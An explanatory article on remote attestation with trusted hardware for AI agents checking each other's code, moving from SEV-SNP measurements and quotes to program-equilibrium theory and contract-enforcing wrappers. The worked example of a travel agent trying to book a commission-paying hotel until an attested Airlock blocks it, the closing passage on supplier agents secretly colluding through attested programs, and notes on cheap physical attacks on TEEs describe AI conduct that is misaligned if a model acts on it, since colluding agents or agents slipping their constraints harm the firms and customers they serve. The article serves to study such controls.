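# Remote attestation and trusted hardware for verifying another agent's code

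## How a machine proves which program it runs

Remote attestation lets a computer prove to a distant party which program it has started. It relies on a *trusted execution environment* (TEE), a part of a processor that isolates a program from the rest of the machine and from the machine's owner. Intel brought TEEs to mass-market processors in 2015 with its Software Guard Extensions (SGX), according to *An Exploratory Study of Attestation Mechanisms for Trusted Execution Environments* (Ménétrey, Göttel and colleagues, 2022). Phones use TEEs to guard fingerprints and cryptographic keys, and cloud companies sell them as "confidential computing" to customers who want to keep the provider's staff from reading their data. More recently, researchers have begun applying TEEs to AI agents, programs built around a language model that plan, call tools and act for a person or a firm.

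Suppose a manufacturer's purchasing agent and a supplier's sales agent are about to agree on a price, each running on a server the other firm cannot inspect. The buyer might get a better deal by disclosing its budget, but only to a program that will use the figure for this one trade and then discard it. The supplier can send the source code of such a program, but an ordinary network connection doesn't show that the supplier's server runs that code and not a copy with one line changed. The supplier's agent, whose program the buyer needs to check, is the *counterpart*. The supplier, which deploys that agent and could otherwise command it, is its *operator*. Whoever controls the server is the *host*, which may be the supplier or a cloud company.

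The proof builds on standard cryptography. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. Changing even one byte of the file changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash. A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone with the matching public key can check. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular party. Certificates can form a chain that starts from a key the checker already accepts, with each key signing the certificate for the next.

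### Isolation, measurement and signature

AMD's version of the technology, Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging (SEV-SNP), is a useful example because *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains each step. SEV-SNP protects a virtual machine, which is a software imitation of a whole computer. Cloud servers run many virtual machines under a managing program, the hypervisor, which can ordinarily read and write all their memory. AMD's design treats the hypervisor as hostile, so the chip encrypts each protected machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor never holds.

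Encryption alone would not stop the hypervisor from tampering with memory, because the hypervisor still decides where in physical memory each page goes. It could put back an old encrypted page, which would still decrypt correctly. A trading agent, for example, could then read an outdated record of how much it has spent. The chip therefore also checks, on every relevant memory access, that the hypervisor has not swapped, moved or replayed the page. SEV-SNP does not try to prevent the host from shutting down the virtual machine. A program, or a whole virtual machine, that runs inside a TEE is called an *enclave*.

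A dishonest program can run in an enclave as well as an honest one, so the buyer also needs to know what is inside. As the enclave starts, a small separate processor on the AMD chip hashes the initial memory page by page and folds each result into a running value:

$$D_{i+1} = H\big(D_i,\ H(\text{page}_i),\ \text{address}_i,\ \text{type}_i,\ \text{permissions}_i\big)$$

Here $H$ is SHA-384, a standard hash function, and $D_i$ is the running value before page $i$. (A few special pages, such as the one that carries the enclave's secret keys, enter with their address but without their contents.) The last value is the enclave's *measurement*. Each step includes the page's address and the previous value, so loading the same code at a different address, or the same pages in a different order, gives a different measurement. A typical launch measurement covers the virtual machine's firmware, the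 Linux kernel, its start-up options, a small initial file system and the starting state of the processor. It does not cover files that the machine mounts later or programs that it downloads, unless the measured code checks them.

A running enclave can request a *quote* from the chip, which is a signed statement of the enclave's measurement (AMD calls it an attestation report). The quote is about a kilobyte long and contains the measurement, the chip's firmware version, various settings, and 64 bytes that the enclave can fill with any data. The chip signs the quote with an *attestation key*, which it derives from its firmware version and from secrets that AMD fused into the silicon. Each chip therefore has its own key, which changes with every firmware update. An intermediate AMD key certifies the attestation key, and AMD's root key certifies the intermediate key. This makes AMD the *trust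 root*, the party whose key ends the chain.

### One attestation, step by step

The buyer's agent checks the supplier's agent as follows.

1. The buyer's agent picks a fresh random number, a *nonce*, and sends it to the supplier's agent.
2. The supplier's enclave generates a new pair of keys and keeps the secret one in its own protected memory. It hashes the nonce together with the public key and passes the hash to the chip for the 64-byte field.
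3. The chip places that hash beside the measurement, signs everything and returns the quote. The enclave forwards the quote and the public key to the buyer.
4. The buyer's agent checks the quote and, if all is well, encrypts its message to the public key it has just received.

The nonce stops the supplier from replaying a quote that it obtained before it changed the program. A signed timestamp may not be a reliable substitute. *RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), the Internet Engineering Task Force's reference description of remote attestation, points out that in many TEEs the only clock sits outside the protected area. The nonce shows that the chip signed the quote after the challenge went out, but the measurement inside the quote still dates from the enclave's launch, which may have been weeks earlier. The public key is there so that only the measured program can read the buyer's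 reply, though tying a quote securely to a live connection takes more care than this outline suggests.

Step 4 involves most of the work. The buyer's agent first checks that AMD's root key signed the intermediate key, and that the intermediate key signed the chip's key. Each certificate must be within its validity dates and absent from AMD's revocation list. The agent should carry its own copy of AMD's root key, since an attacker on the network could otherwise supply a false root to go with a false quote. It then checks the signature on the quote. These checks show only that a genuine AMD chip produced the quote, so a supplier running a malicious program on a genuine AMD chip would pass them all.

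The remaining checks concern the quote's contents, and all of them are necessary even if the signature is valid. The firmware version must be recent enough, because older versions may have known vulnerabilities. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* likewise describes relying parties comparing an Intel platform's report with a signed reference after each round of updates. The debug flag must be off, because a host can inspect an enclave it launched in debug mode. The measurement must equal the value the buyer expects for the agreed program, and the 64-byte field must equal the hash of the buyer's own nonce and the key it received.

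Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, tested such checks on an agent running in Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's TEE. When they changed a line of the protected code, the measurement failed to match in all 10 trials. The signature check failed in all 100 trials where they changed a random byte of the quote, and the hashes failed to match in all 100 trials where they altered the agent's answer after the platform had signed a hash of it. Producing a quote took about 98 milliseconds and checking one about 5, compared with the two or three seconds the agent needed to reply. The tests show that the checking code detects such changes, but they don't cover an attacker who has extracted an attestation key from a chip and can sign anything.

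The buyer's agent can have another party check the quote. Birkholz and colleagues separate the *verifier*, which appraises the quote, from the *relying party*, which acts on the result. In their passport model, the supplier's agent sends its quote to a verifier, gets back a signed result and shows that result to everyone it deals with. In their background-check model, the buyer's agent forwards the supplier's quote, without reading it, to a verifier it chooses. In both models, the buyer's agent doesn't have to handle each chip maker's quote format, but it has to trust one more party, which it could avoid by running the checks in its own code.

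### When both sides must prove themselves

The supplier has the same concern about the buyer. Ménétrey and colleagues describe a protocol for Arm processors that lets each party verify the other in three messages. The first party sends its identity and its half of a key exchange. The second replies with its own identity and half, plus a quote computed over the secret that the two halves produce. The first party then returns its own quote over the same secret. If both quotes pass, the parties derive encryption keys from the secret and begin to communicate. However, one party must send its quote first, and a quote can help an attacker by revealing, for instance, that a machine runs weak firmware. Birkholz and colleagues therefore note that one side's evidence must typically be safe to show to a party that has not yet been verified.

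A stranger difficulty appears when each program has to recognise the other by its measurement. Let $m_A$ and $m_B$ be the two measurements. If each program's code contains the value that it expects of its partner, then

$$m_A = H(\text{code}_A, m_B), \qquad m_B = H(\text{code}_B, m_A),$$

and with a sound hash function nobody can find values that satisfy both. The programmers could leave the expected value out of the code and load it after launch, but then whoever loads it decides whom the enclave accepts. They could have each enclave accept any program that a particular organisation has signed, which brings that organisation into the circle of trust.

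MAGE, a scheme for Intel SGX that Ménétrey and colleagues cite, uses SGX's page-by-page hashing to avoid the need for a third party. Every enclave in the group ends with the same block of data, which lists each member's *unfinished* hash, covering everything before the block. To compute its partner's measurement, an enclave takes the partner's unfinished hash from the list and continues it over the shared block. No finished measurement appears in the code, which avoids a circular dependency. *Bootstrapping Mutual Attestation with Kleene's Second Recursion Theorem* (2026) approaches mutual attestation through computability theory. Kleene's theorem guarantees that a program can compute with its own source text, as self-reproducing programs do.

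Designers of agent protocols have begun to include attestation exchanges. In *InterSAGE* (2026), each agent's private keys sit in an isolated kernel, and the two kernels challenge each other directly or use a remote attestation service. When both agents run on the same host, the exchange needs only local operations. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey, describes CrossGuard, a protocol that lets Intel and AMD enclaves attest to each other through records on a blockchain. Another survey, *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), highlights Omega, a system whose agents include an attested identity in their messages. That identity commits the sender to its whole configuration, including the base model, any fine-tuned additions to it and the tools, and peers can check it before they let a new agent join a shared task.

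### From a hash to readable source code

The check works only if the buyer knows which value to expect, and an AMD measurement is 48 bytes that look random. The buyer's engineers can read the supplier's source code and confirm that it discards the budget figure, but the chip hashes the compiled program, not the source. To connect the two, the engineers compile the source themselves, compute the measurement that the result should have, and compare it with the one from the chip. A public tool, sev-snp-measure, computes the measurement from the firmware, the kernel, the initial file system, the kernel's start-up options and the number of virtual processors.

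The comparison only works if the supplier's build is *reproducible*, meaning that the same source always compiles to the same bytes. Asad and colleagues list common obstacles: a compiler that behaves differently from run to run, a software library whose version can change between builds, and a timestamp embedded in the output. Any one of these changes the measurement completely, and the buyer cannot tell whether a harmless timestamp or a back door caused the change. When developers cannot make a build reproducible, *Attestable Builds* (2025) proposes running the compiler itself inside a TEE, so that the hardware attests which source went in and which program came out.

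*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that an agent with proprietary code can prove that the code ran unmodified without convincing anyone that it is trustworthy. One solution is to rely on a signer. AMD lets the owner of a virtual machine sign the expected measurement in advance, and the quote then includes a hash of the owner's key, so a buyer can accept any program approved by, for example, a known auditor. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* suggests another solution, in which a language model inside a TEE reads the secret code, scores it for vulnerabilities and back doors, and publishes the score with a hash of the code. A signature does not improve the model's audit, so the buyer still depends on the audit's quality.

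### The hardware on offer

The main products follow the same pattern but differ in what they protect, what goes into the measurement and whose key ends the chain.

| Hardware | What it isolates | What it measures | Who signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | Part of an application | The code and data in the enclave at the start | Intel's quoting enclave; the chain ends at Intel |
| Intel TDX | A whole virtual machine | The initial image, plus later components in four run-time registers | A quoting enclave; the chain ends at Intel |
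| AMD SEV-SNP | A whole virtual machine | Initial memory and processor state, at launch only | The chip's secure processor; the chain ends at AMD |
| AWS Nitro Enclaves | A separate image with its own Linux kernel | The enclave image | Amazon's Nitro platform; the chain ends at AWS |
| NVIDIA confidential GPUs | GPU memory, with encrypted links to the processor and to other GPUs | GPU firmware and configuration | The GPU, with a key unique to it; the chain ends at NVIDIA |

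Intel's method of producing a signature is the most indirect. An SGX program first produces a report that only another enclave on the same chip can check. Intel's *quoting enclave* checks the report and replaces the local proof with a signature that outsiders can verify. In 2022, Ménétrey and colleagues described this step as using EPID, a group signature scheme in which a signature identifies a group of chips rather than a single one. Intel has since been withdrawing the attestation service that used EPID and directing customers to a newer system with ordinary signatures.

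Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), Intel's design for whole virtual machines, uses the same arrangement, because SGX enclaves sign its quotes, according to Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) in *Proof of Cloud*. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reports that Intel will drop SGX after that generation of server chips in favour of TDX, with support for existing machines into the early 2030s. Presumably TDX on later chips will need a different way to sign. The shift makes sense for agents, since a developer has to rewrite an application to fit SGX, while TDX can run an agent and its operating system more or less unchanged.

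Intel's and AMD's designs treat the cloud company's software as a potential attacker, whereas Nitro requires the buyer to trust Amazon. Jin and colleagues state that they trust Amazon's hypervisor to measure the code correctly and to protect the keys. Nitro may work well if the supplier rents its server from Amazon and the buyer is satisfied that Amazon would not collude with the supplier.

Large models run on GPUs, and a protected virtual machine that sends its data to an unprotected GPU exposes much of that data. NVIDIA's confidential mode, available from its H100 chips onward, keeps the host out of GPU memory and encrypts traffic between the GPU and the CPU. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) traces a chain of five certificates from the GPU's attestation key to NVIDIA's root. The verifier then compares each firmware measurement with a "golden list" of allowed values. A buyer whose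 counterpart runs its model on such a GPU therefore needs one proof for the virtual machine and another for the GPU. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a setup in which the verifier checks a TDX quote for the virtual machine together with the GPU's own report. The GPU's report identifies its firmware and settings but not the model it is running, so the program on the CPU has to identify the model.

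### Isolation, identity and possession

People who call a machine "attested" may mean that its memory is isolated, that it loaded a particular program, or that a particular firm holds it. These claims are independent. Many computers contain a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip that can sign hashes of whatever the machine booted. A supplier who owns such a computer could prove that it loaded the agreed program and still read the buyer's budget from its memory. An enclave whose measurement nobody recognises would protect the buyer's secret from the host but expose it to an unknown program. A valid quote from SEV-SNP or TDX supports the claims about both isolation and code identity, provided the hardware is secure. Judging whether the code is any good still requires reading it.

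Such a quote does not show who holds the machine. Rezabek and colleagues' central complaint is that the quote certifies a genuine chip and a measured program but carries no evidence of where the chip is, so an operator can run the enclave on its own premises and still produce a valid quote. According to *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026), GPU attestation does not establish the machine's physical location either. AMD's quotes normally include an identifier for the individual chip, but this helps only someone who knows which firm owns which chip, and AMD offers cloud companies an alternative key that leaves the identifier out.

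Chip makers' security promises assume that the processor's owner won't attack it physically. Asad and colleagues note that SEV-SNP's design assumes a cloud company may misuse the hypervisor it operates but won't attack the silicon. Rezabek and colleagues put the cost of tapping the memory bus, the wiring between processor and memory, at under $1,000. When researchers extended one such attack to newer Intel servers in 2025, Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) announcement repeated that such physical attacks were out of scope. Trusting the owner is much more reasonable when the server belongs to a large cloud company with a reputation to lose than when it belongs to the supplier, which stands to gain from reading the buyer's budget. Birkholz and colleagues suggest that a verifier can trust only particular devices in known hands, rather than every device a manufacturer has made. The buyer could do this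 by asking someone other than the supplier for a *custody endorsement*, a signed statement of who physically holds the processor.

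## The case for cooperation between attested programs

Suppose for now that the chips are sound and nobody has tampered with them, so the buyer's agent can be certain which program the supplier's enclave started. That certainty could do more than protect one budget figure. Game theory research on programs that can read each other's code suggests that two selfish firms could cooperate where each would otherwise cheat the other, even without a court, a reputation or the prospect of dealing again to keep them honest. This is the strongest argument for attestation between agents.

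### A program that cooperates with its own copy

The trade goes best if the buyer reveals its budget and the supplier reveals its true costs. Each agent can then use the other's figure only as agreed (cooperate) or exploit it (defect). This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. The table gives a standard set of payoffs, with the buyer's first.

| | Supplier cooperates | Supplier defects |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
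| Buyer defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The usual labels are $T$ for the temptation to defect (5), $R$ for the reward of mutual cooperation (3), $P$ for the punishment of mutual defection (1) and $S$ for the sucker's payoff (0). If the firms meet only once, then whatever one does, the other does better by defecting, since 5 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. Both defect and get 1, although both would prefer 3.

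*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) changed the game so that players submit programs instead of moves. Because a program is also a file, each one can read the other's text before it picks a move. Tennenholtz's program compares the two texts, cooperates if they are identical and defects if they differ.

A pair of programs is a *program equilibrium* if neither player can raise its expected payoff by submitting a different program while the other player's program stays the same. Two copies of Tennenholtz's program form a program equilibrium. Their texts match, so both cooperate and each firm gets 3. If the supplier submits any other program, the texts no longer match and the buyer's program defects. The supplier can then get at most 1, by defecting too, so it loses by switching. The same reasoning applies to the buyer.

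This proof does not use the temptation payoff $T$. A firm that deviates never meets a cooperating counterpart, because the deviation makes the counterpart defect. Raising $T$ from 5 to 5,000 would therefore leave the equilibrium intact. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, credits McAfee (1984) and Howard (1988) with showing the idea before Tennenholtz's paper did.

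The proof shows that cooperation can be stable, but not that the firms will reach it. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, since neither firm gains by cooperating with a program that defects regardless of the other's code. One firm has to propose the cooperative program and the other has to adopt it.

An equilibrium also doesn't have to be fair. A player's *threat point* is the lowest payoff that the others can hold it to, which is 1 in the table above. Tennenholtz proved that in any finite game, every outcome that the players' strategies can produce and that gives everyone at least their threat point is the outcome of some program equilibrium. In that equilibrium, all players submit the same program, which lists each player's part and a punishment for each possible deviator.

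In the example, such a program could have the buyer always cooperate and the supplier defect two thirds of the time. The supplier would average about 4.3 and the buyer exactly 1, and neither could gain by switching. Agents that learn to bargain may well reach a similarly unequal split. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) cites experiments in which one agent learned to propose contracts that gave it nearly all the gains from cooperation.

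### Why an exact match is fragile

Tennenholtz's program defects against a copy of itself that has one extra comment, and against the same logic written in another programming language. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) compares a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques.

Attestation makes the matching even stricter. A measurement covers more than the agent's code, so two firms with identical source code may get different values if one rented a machine with an extra virtual processor. Each chip maker also computes measurements in its own way, so a buyer on AMD hardware and a supplier on Intel hardware could never match. In either case, both programs would defect even though both firms were honest.

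A longer list of acceptable programs would help a little, but Barasz and colleagues object that somebody has to draw it up beforehand and check that every program on it would cooperate in return. This puts the difficult reasoning outside the program. *They don't care about this* (2026), a study of how reproducible enclave builds are in practice, also notes that auditing source code and compiling it to get a trusted measurement takes more time and expertise than most end users have. Researchers have therefore looked for programs that can evaluate an unfamiliar counterpart themselves.

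### Cooperation by proof

Barasz and colleagues study a program they call FairBot, which searches for a proof, in a formal system such as Peano arithmetic, that its counterpart will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof and defects otherwise. It can't be exploited as long as the formal system proves only true statements, because it never cooperates without a proof that the other side will.

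It is less obvious what two FairBots do when they meet. Each is waiting for a proof about the other, which seems to go round in a circle. Let $A$ be the statement that the buyer's FairBot cooperates and $B$ the statement that the supplier's does. Write $\Box A$ for "a proof of $A$ exists". Anyone who reads the two programs can prove that $\Box B \to A$ and $\Box A \to B$. A proof that both cooperate would contain a proof of each, so both would in fact cooperate:

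$$\Box(A \wedge B) \to (A \wedge B).$$

So far, this shows only that a proof of $A \wedge B$ would make $A \wedge B$ true. By Löb's theorem, if a system such as Peano arithmetic can prove that a proof of some statement would make the statement true, then it can prove the statement itself. It can therefore prove $A \wedge B$, so both searches succeed and both programs cooperate. This doesn't depend on the programs having the same text, so two FairBots written in different languages also cooperate.

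FairBot in this form isn't quite a working program, because its unlimited search might never end. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, limit the search to proofs of at most $k$ characters. They use a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of bounded length to show that two such programs cooperate if $k$ is large enough. When they asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, around 95% guessed that the programs would find no proof within the limit and would defect.

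The same theorem can also lead to mutual defection. Critch and colleagues consider a program that seems friendlier because it cooperates unless it finds a proof that its counterpart will defect. Two such programs defect against each other, because each finds a proof that the other will defect and acts on it, which makes the proof's conclusion true. Critch and colleagues suggest that institutions about to open their workings to each other first adopt the stricter rule of cooperating only on evidence of cooperation.

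FairBot cooperates even with a program that always cooperates, so it scores 3 when it could have scored 5 by defecting. PrudentBot, also from Barasz and colleagues, additionally requires a proof that the counterpart would defect against a program that always defects. It therefore defects against the unconditional cooperator, but still cooperates with FairBot and with itself.

The practical obstacles are larger. Searching all possible proofs in alphabetical order takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues answer that the programs could finish in a fraction of a second by trying the known proof of mutual cooperation first, but they leave open whether a realistic version can run on an ordinary computer. Proof-based programs also cooperate only with counterparts they can analyse. If the supplier's program cooperates but its code is too tangled for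 the buyer's program to prove that it does, the buyer's program defects.

### Cooperation by simulation

The buyer's program could instead run the supplier's program and see what it does. But if the supplier's program does the same, each run starts another and neither finishes. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) avoids this loop with a program that has a small probability $\varepsilon$ of cooperating without running the counterpart's program. Otherwise, it runs the counterpart's program with itself as the opponent and copies the result. Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move.

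Two copies always cooperate. At each level of simulation, the program has a probability $\varepsilon$ of cooperating without simulating the other program, and every level above copies that cooperation. A chain contains $1/\varepsilon$ runs on average, or 20 runs if $\varepsilon$ is 5%. A ten-line program can finish 20 runs quickly, but an agent that needs several seconds to reply would take a minute or more.

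The probability $\varepsilon$ has to be small, or the other side could profit from it. Imagine that the supplier submits a program that defects with a small probability $\delta$. Defecting gains it 2 when the buyer cooperates (5 instead of 3), which is worth about $2\delta$ on average. But with probability $1-\varepsilon$ the buyer's program runs a fresh copy of the supplier's, and that copy defects with probability $\delta$. The buyer's program then defects, and the supplier gets 0 instead of 3. The average loss is about $3(1-\varepsilon)\delta$, so occasional defection doesn't pay as long as

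$$2 \le 3(1-\varepsilon), \quad \text{that is,} \quad \varepsilon \le \tfrac{1}{3}.$$

Under the same condition, defecting more often doesn't help either. Oesterheld's 2022 note uses a temptation payoff of 4 instead of 5, and the same calculation then gives his stated limit of 2/3.

Oesterheld also proves in that note that FairBot, PrudentBot, a third proof-based program and his own simulating program all cooperate with one another, provided that PrudentBot allows for the simulator's small chance of cooperating with anyone. The exact-copy program cooperates with none of them. Compatibility between methods matters because different firms are unlikely to settle on the same one for their agents.

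Cooper et al. (2025), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, extend Oesterheld's program to many more outcomes. They prove a general theorem like Tennenholtz's for simulating programs that can all see the same random numbers. They also show that without shared random numbers, simulation cannot reach some of the outcomes Tennenholtz obtained with text comparison. Simulation still has one large advantage for AI agents. Anyone who has a large neural network can run it, but proving anything about its output may be difficult or impossible, as Cooper et al. point out.

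### What the theory takes for granted

All of these results assume that each program receives the other's true code. In practice, the supplier could show the buyer one program and run another. Sun and colleagues describe the same problem in machine learning, where some training methods let an agent use its opponent's parameters and so need proof that the opponent is running them. If a mediator supplies the proof, it can take a bribe to misreport, and no single agent can show that the mediator cheated. Attestation replaces the mediator's report with a signature from the chip.

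A quote therefore satisfies the assumption that the code shown is the code that runs. If the program is public and puts a hash of its input and output into the quote, the buyer also knows that the program produced that output from that input, as Jin and colleagues explain.

The theory also assumes that a player cannot swap its program after the other has read it. Isolation helps because the supplier can't edit a program inside a running enclave. But the supplier could run two programs, using the agreed one to answer the buyer's challenge and another to conduct the trade. The buyer should therefore accept only moves authenticated with the key that came with the quote.

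The theory also assumes that the program alone determines the move, which attestation does not guarantee. The supplier's enclave may run the agreed program and decide to cooperate, while an employee with the same bank login takes the money. The buyer would then lose despite an accurate quote. The theory further assumes that each program receives the other's code directly, whereas real agents exchange code over networks that their hosts control.

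### Building the protocol

Tennenholtz's program must be able to recognise a copy of itself. An enclave can't include its own measurement in its code, for the same circular reason that two enclaves can't include each other's, but it can get the value from the chip. The two firms could then proceed as follows.

1. They agree on the source code and each launches the compiled program in its own enclave.
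2. Each enclave generates a key for the connection and another that controls the firm's stake, such as a payment account. The firm moves its stake under that key, which never leaves the enclave.
3. The enclaves exchange nonces and quotes and run all the usual checks.
4. Each program reads its own measurement from the chip and compares it with the measurement in the counterpart's quote.
5. If the two are equal, the program uses the second key to make the cooperative move. Otherwise it defects.

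The program has to read its measurement over a path that the host cannot alter. Otherwise the host could supply another program's measurement, and the program would mistake that other program for its twin. Step 2 is just as important, because it prevents the operator from controlling the move. It is an example of *key encumbrance*, which means keeping a secret key inside an enclave so that it can be used only under a fixed policy. This works for actions that depend on keys, such as payments, signatures and access to data, but it can't enforce physical actions, such as a supplier loading a truck.

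Step 4 changes for firms that want to use proof or simulation instead. The supplier sends its program, and the buyer's enclave checks that the program's hash matches the measurement in the quote, then analyses or runs it. This works with unfamiliar programs but requires each firm to hand over its code. Sun and colleagues expect many agents to refuse for privacy or commercial reasons.

Even with perfect hardware, the supplier can still exploit the protocol because it controls its own enclave's network connection. It can let its quote reach the buyer but block the buyer's quote. The buyer's program finds a match and cooperates, while the supplier's program receives no valid quote and defects, as its code specifies. The supplier therefore collects 5 while running exactly the agreed program. Extra acknowledgements don't help, since the supplier can block whichever message comes last. A more promising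 solution is to put both moves under a single program that carries out either both or neither.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes what is probably the closest published design to this. Two parties write their agreement in a formal language, and before signing, both use remote attestation to check one open program, the Airlock. The Airlock holds whatever is at stake and is the agent's only way to act on the outside world. Before each action, the agent must supply a proof that the action respects the contract whatever happens. The Airlock checks the proof and performs the action only if it is correct.

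In their worked example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to book three nights and obtain a visa. The contract caps spending at 2,000 euros, allows only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10, and lets the agency's agent send the passport only to the consulate. The Airlock holds the agency's fee of 300 euros. The agency's agent first tries to book a partner hotel that pays commission. The hotel has no rating, so the agent can't prove that it meets the contract, and the booking fails. The agent asks for a rating, gets 5 and still can't book. It then books a hotel rated 8 for 900 euros. Once it has the three nights and the visa, it proves that the job is complete, and the Airlock pays the fee without asking the family. If the consulate refuses the visa or the job isn't complete within 30 days, the family gets the fee back.

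Tennenholtz's program makes defection unprofitable but leaves each player free to defect, whereas the Airlock removes the forbidden actions. It therefore works whatever the agent's goals, and even if nobody can read the agent's code. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the contract's terms hold throughout for every agent, including a malicious one, and have checked the mathematics in Lean, a language for machine-checkable proofs. The paper covers only one agent under one contract.

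The guarantee still depends on the proof checker, the rest of the Airlock's software and the accuracy of its descriptions of the tools. Some terms, such as the hotel ratings, also need judgement. The ratings come from a language model with a fixed prompt, and the parties agree to treat its verdict as true. Ciliberto and colleagues write in one place that a third party trusted by both sides could run the Airlock, and in another that anyone may host it because the parties check what runs rather than who runs it. The second claim goes further than the chip makers' promises, which don't cover physical attacks by the machine's owner, so a family would be unwise to let the travel agency host the Airlock in its own office.

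### How much forgery the scheme can tolerate

Real quotes are less than certain. Let $q$ be the probability that a quote which passes every check is nonetheless false and comes from a program that defects. A firm that runs the agreed program then gets $R$ with probability $1-q$ and $S$ with probability $q$. If it runs a different program, honest counterparts notice the mismatch and defect, and forgers defect anyway, so it gets at most $P$. Running the agreed program is the better choice when

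$$(1-q)R + qS > P, \quad \text{that is,} \quad q < \frac{R-P}{R-S}.$$

With payoffs of 3, 1 and 0 the limit is 2/3. If one quote in ten is false, cooperating is worth 2.7 on average. If half are false, it is worth 1.5, which still beats 1. On these numbers the scheme seems remarkably tolerant of bad hardware. (The limit equals Oesterheld's limit on $\varepsilon$ for his own payoffs, but the two answer different questions.)

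The tolerance depends heavily on how much a firm loses when a counterpart exploits it. If the supplier could use the buyer's figures to do lasting damage, so that $S$ was −47 instead of 0, the tolerance would fall from 2/3 to $2/50$, or 4%. It would be far lower for a contract that exposes a firm's main trade secret. The 2/3 figure is high mostly because the textbook example has mild payoffs.

The formula also treats $q$ as fixed, but a firm that can forge a quote has a reason to do so, because it gets $T$ instead of $R$. In practice, $q$ combines several risks. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) notes that the strength of attestation evidence depends on the TEE, how current the list of approved software is, and how much one trusts the chip maker's attestation service. Nobody can reliably quantify these risks, so a firm would have to decide using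 a rough upper bound on $q$ and a realistic estimate of its worst loss.

### Disclosing secrets on condition

The buyer doesn't know the supplier's costs and the supplier doesn't know the buyer's budget, whereas both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma know all the payoffs. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved that selfish bargaining under this kind of uncertainty can't always be efficient, so some deals that would benefit both sides fail. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) examines whether programs that can read each other's code could avoid such failures.

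Their example is a dispute between two countries. Country 1 offers to split some territory, and war follows if country 2 refuses. Country 1 doesn't know whether country 2's army is strong. If it thinks a strong army is unlikely, it offers too little, so a strong country 2 fights. Country 2 could let in inspectors to prove its strength, but they would also discover its army's weak point, which country 1 could then attack. Country 2 therefore refuses inspections, and war follows, although both would have been better off settling.

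DiGiovanni and Clifton give each player a *commitment device*, a rule that sets the player's action and disclosures based on the other players' devices. Country 2's device could reveal everything if country 1's device commits country 1 not to attack the weak point, and nothing otherwise. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* points out that ordinary legal contracts have a similar form, because each party's promise to honour the contract is conditional on the other's. DiGiovanni and Clifton add conditional disclosure.

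DiGiovanni and Clifton's main theorem is that any achievable outcome, including any efficient one, can be an equilibrium if it gives each player, whatever its private information, at least what that player could get while the others were punishing it. The proof resembles Tennenholtz's. If everyone uses the agreed devices, they all disclose their information and play the agreed actions. If one player uses another device, the others tell it nothing, share information among themselves and punish it, so it gains nothing by switching. DiGiovanni and Clifton then extend Oesterheld's simulation method to build a version with actual programs, in which a player might gain by switching, but only by a very small amount.

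They described such abilities in 2023 as "inaccessible to current systems". An enclave seems to supply part of what those systems lacked, since the buyer's program can encrypt the budget to a key that only a particular measured program holds. But their model also assumes that players can't disclose false information. The supplier's operator could type a false cost into a correct program, and the quote would look the same. Sun and colleagues raise this problem for commitment devices in general, where a commitment may be credible even though its inputs misrepresent the world. The enclave could fetch the cost directly from the supplier's accounting system or bank, but the buyer would then have to trust whoever runs that source.

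Sun and colleagues' position paper argues from examples instead of proving a theorem. They are interested in commitments that rest on cryptography and smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain), because people already use these with a great deal of money at stake. Their examples show the risks of such commitments as much as the promise. On blockchains, the parties who order transactions can see what others plan to do and insert their own trades just before or after. A shared enclave would hide the contents of the moves from its host, but the host could still delay or drop messages. The cheaper alternative, watching for breaches and fining them, works badly when a single breach can be worth more than the fine. The paper mentions incidents in which attackers exploited this imbalance and caused losses of 20 million dollars.

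Ondras's *Lean-Verified Handshake* takes a more formal approach, with computer-checked proofs about the Stag Hunt. This game is easier than the Prisoner's Dilemma because mutual cooperation is the best result for everyone, and an agent defects only because it fears that the others will. In his scheme all agents go through a *wrapper*, software that takes each agent's attested choice and makes it binding. He proves, for two players and for larger groups, that attesting "cooperate" never leaves an agent worse off than attesting "defect", whatever the others do, and sometimes leaves it better off.

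The proofs assume a truthful *oracle*, a source that correctly reports what each agent has committed to do. Ondras states this assumption explicitly and gives an example of an oracle that violates it, to show that the proofs need it. TEE attestation is one candidate for the oracle, but he only sketches that part of the design. A companion paper, *Axiom-Audited Trustworthy Formalization of Game-Theoretic Commitment in Lean*, describes the single trust assumption as the claim that an attestation faithfully reflects intent. A quote reports which program is running. That is enough to establish intent for Tennenholtz's program, because anyone can tell from its text what it will do, but not for a program that calls a language model to decide what to do next.

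## The warning about secret collusion

Two suppliers that want to charge the manufacturer more could use the same kind of protocol that lets a buyer and a supplier trust each other. Each would attest a program that charges the high price as long as the other's program does the same. Program equilibrium theory applies to them too, because it covers only the players who submit programs, and the manufacturer paying the higher price doesn't submit one.

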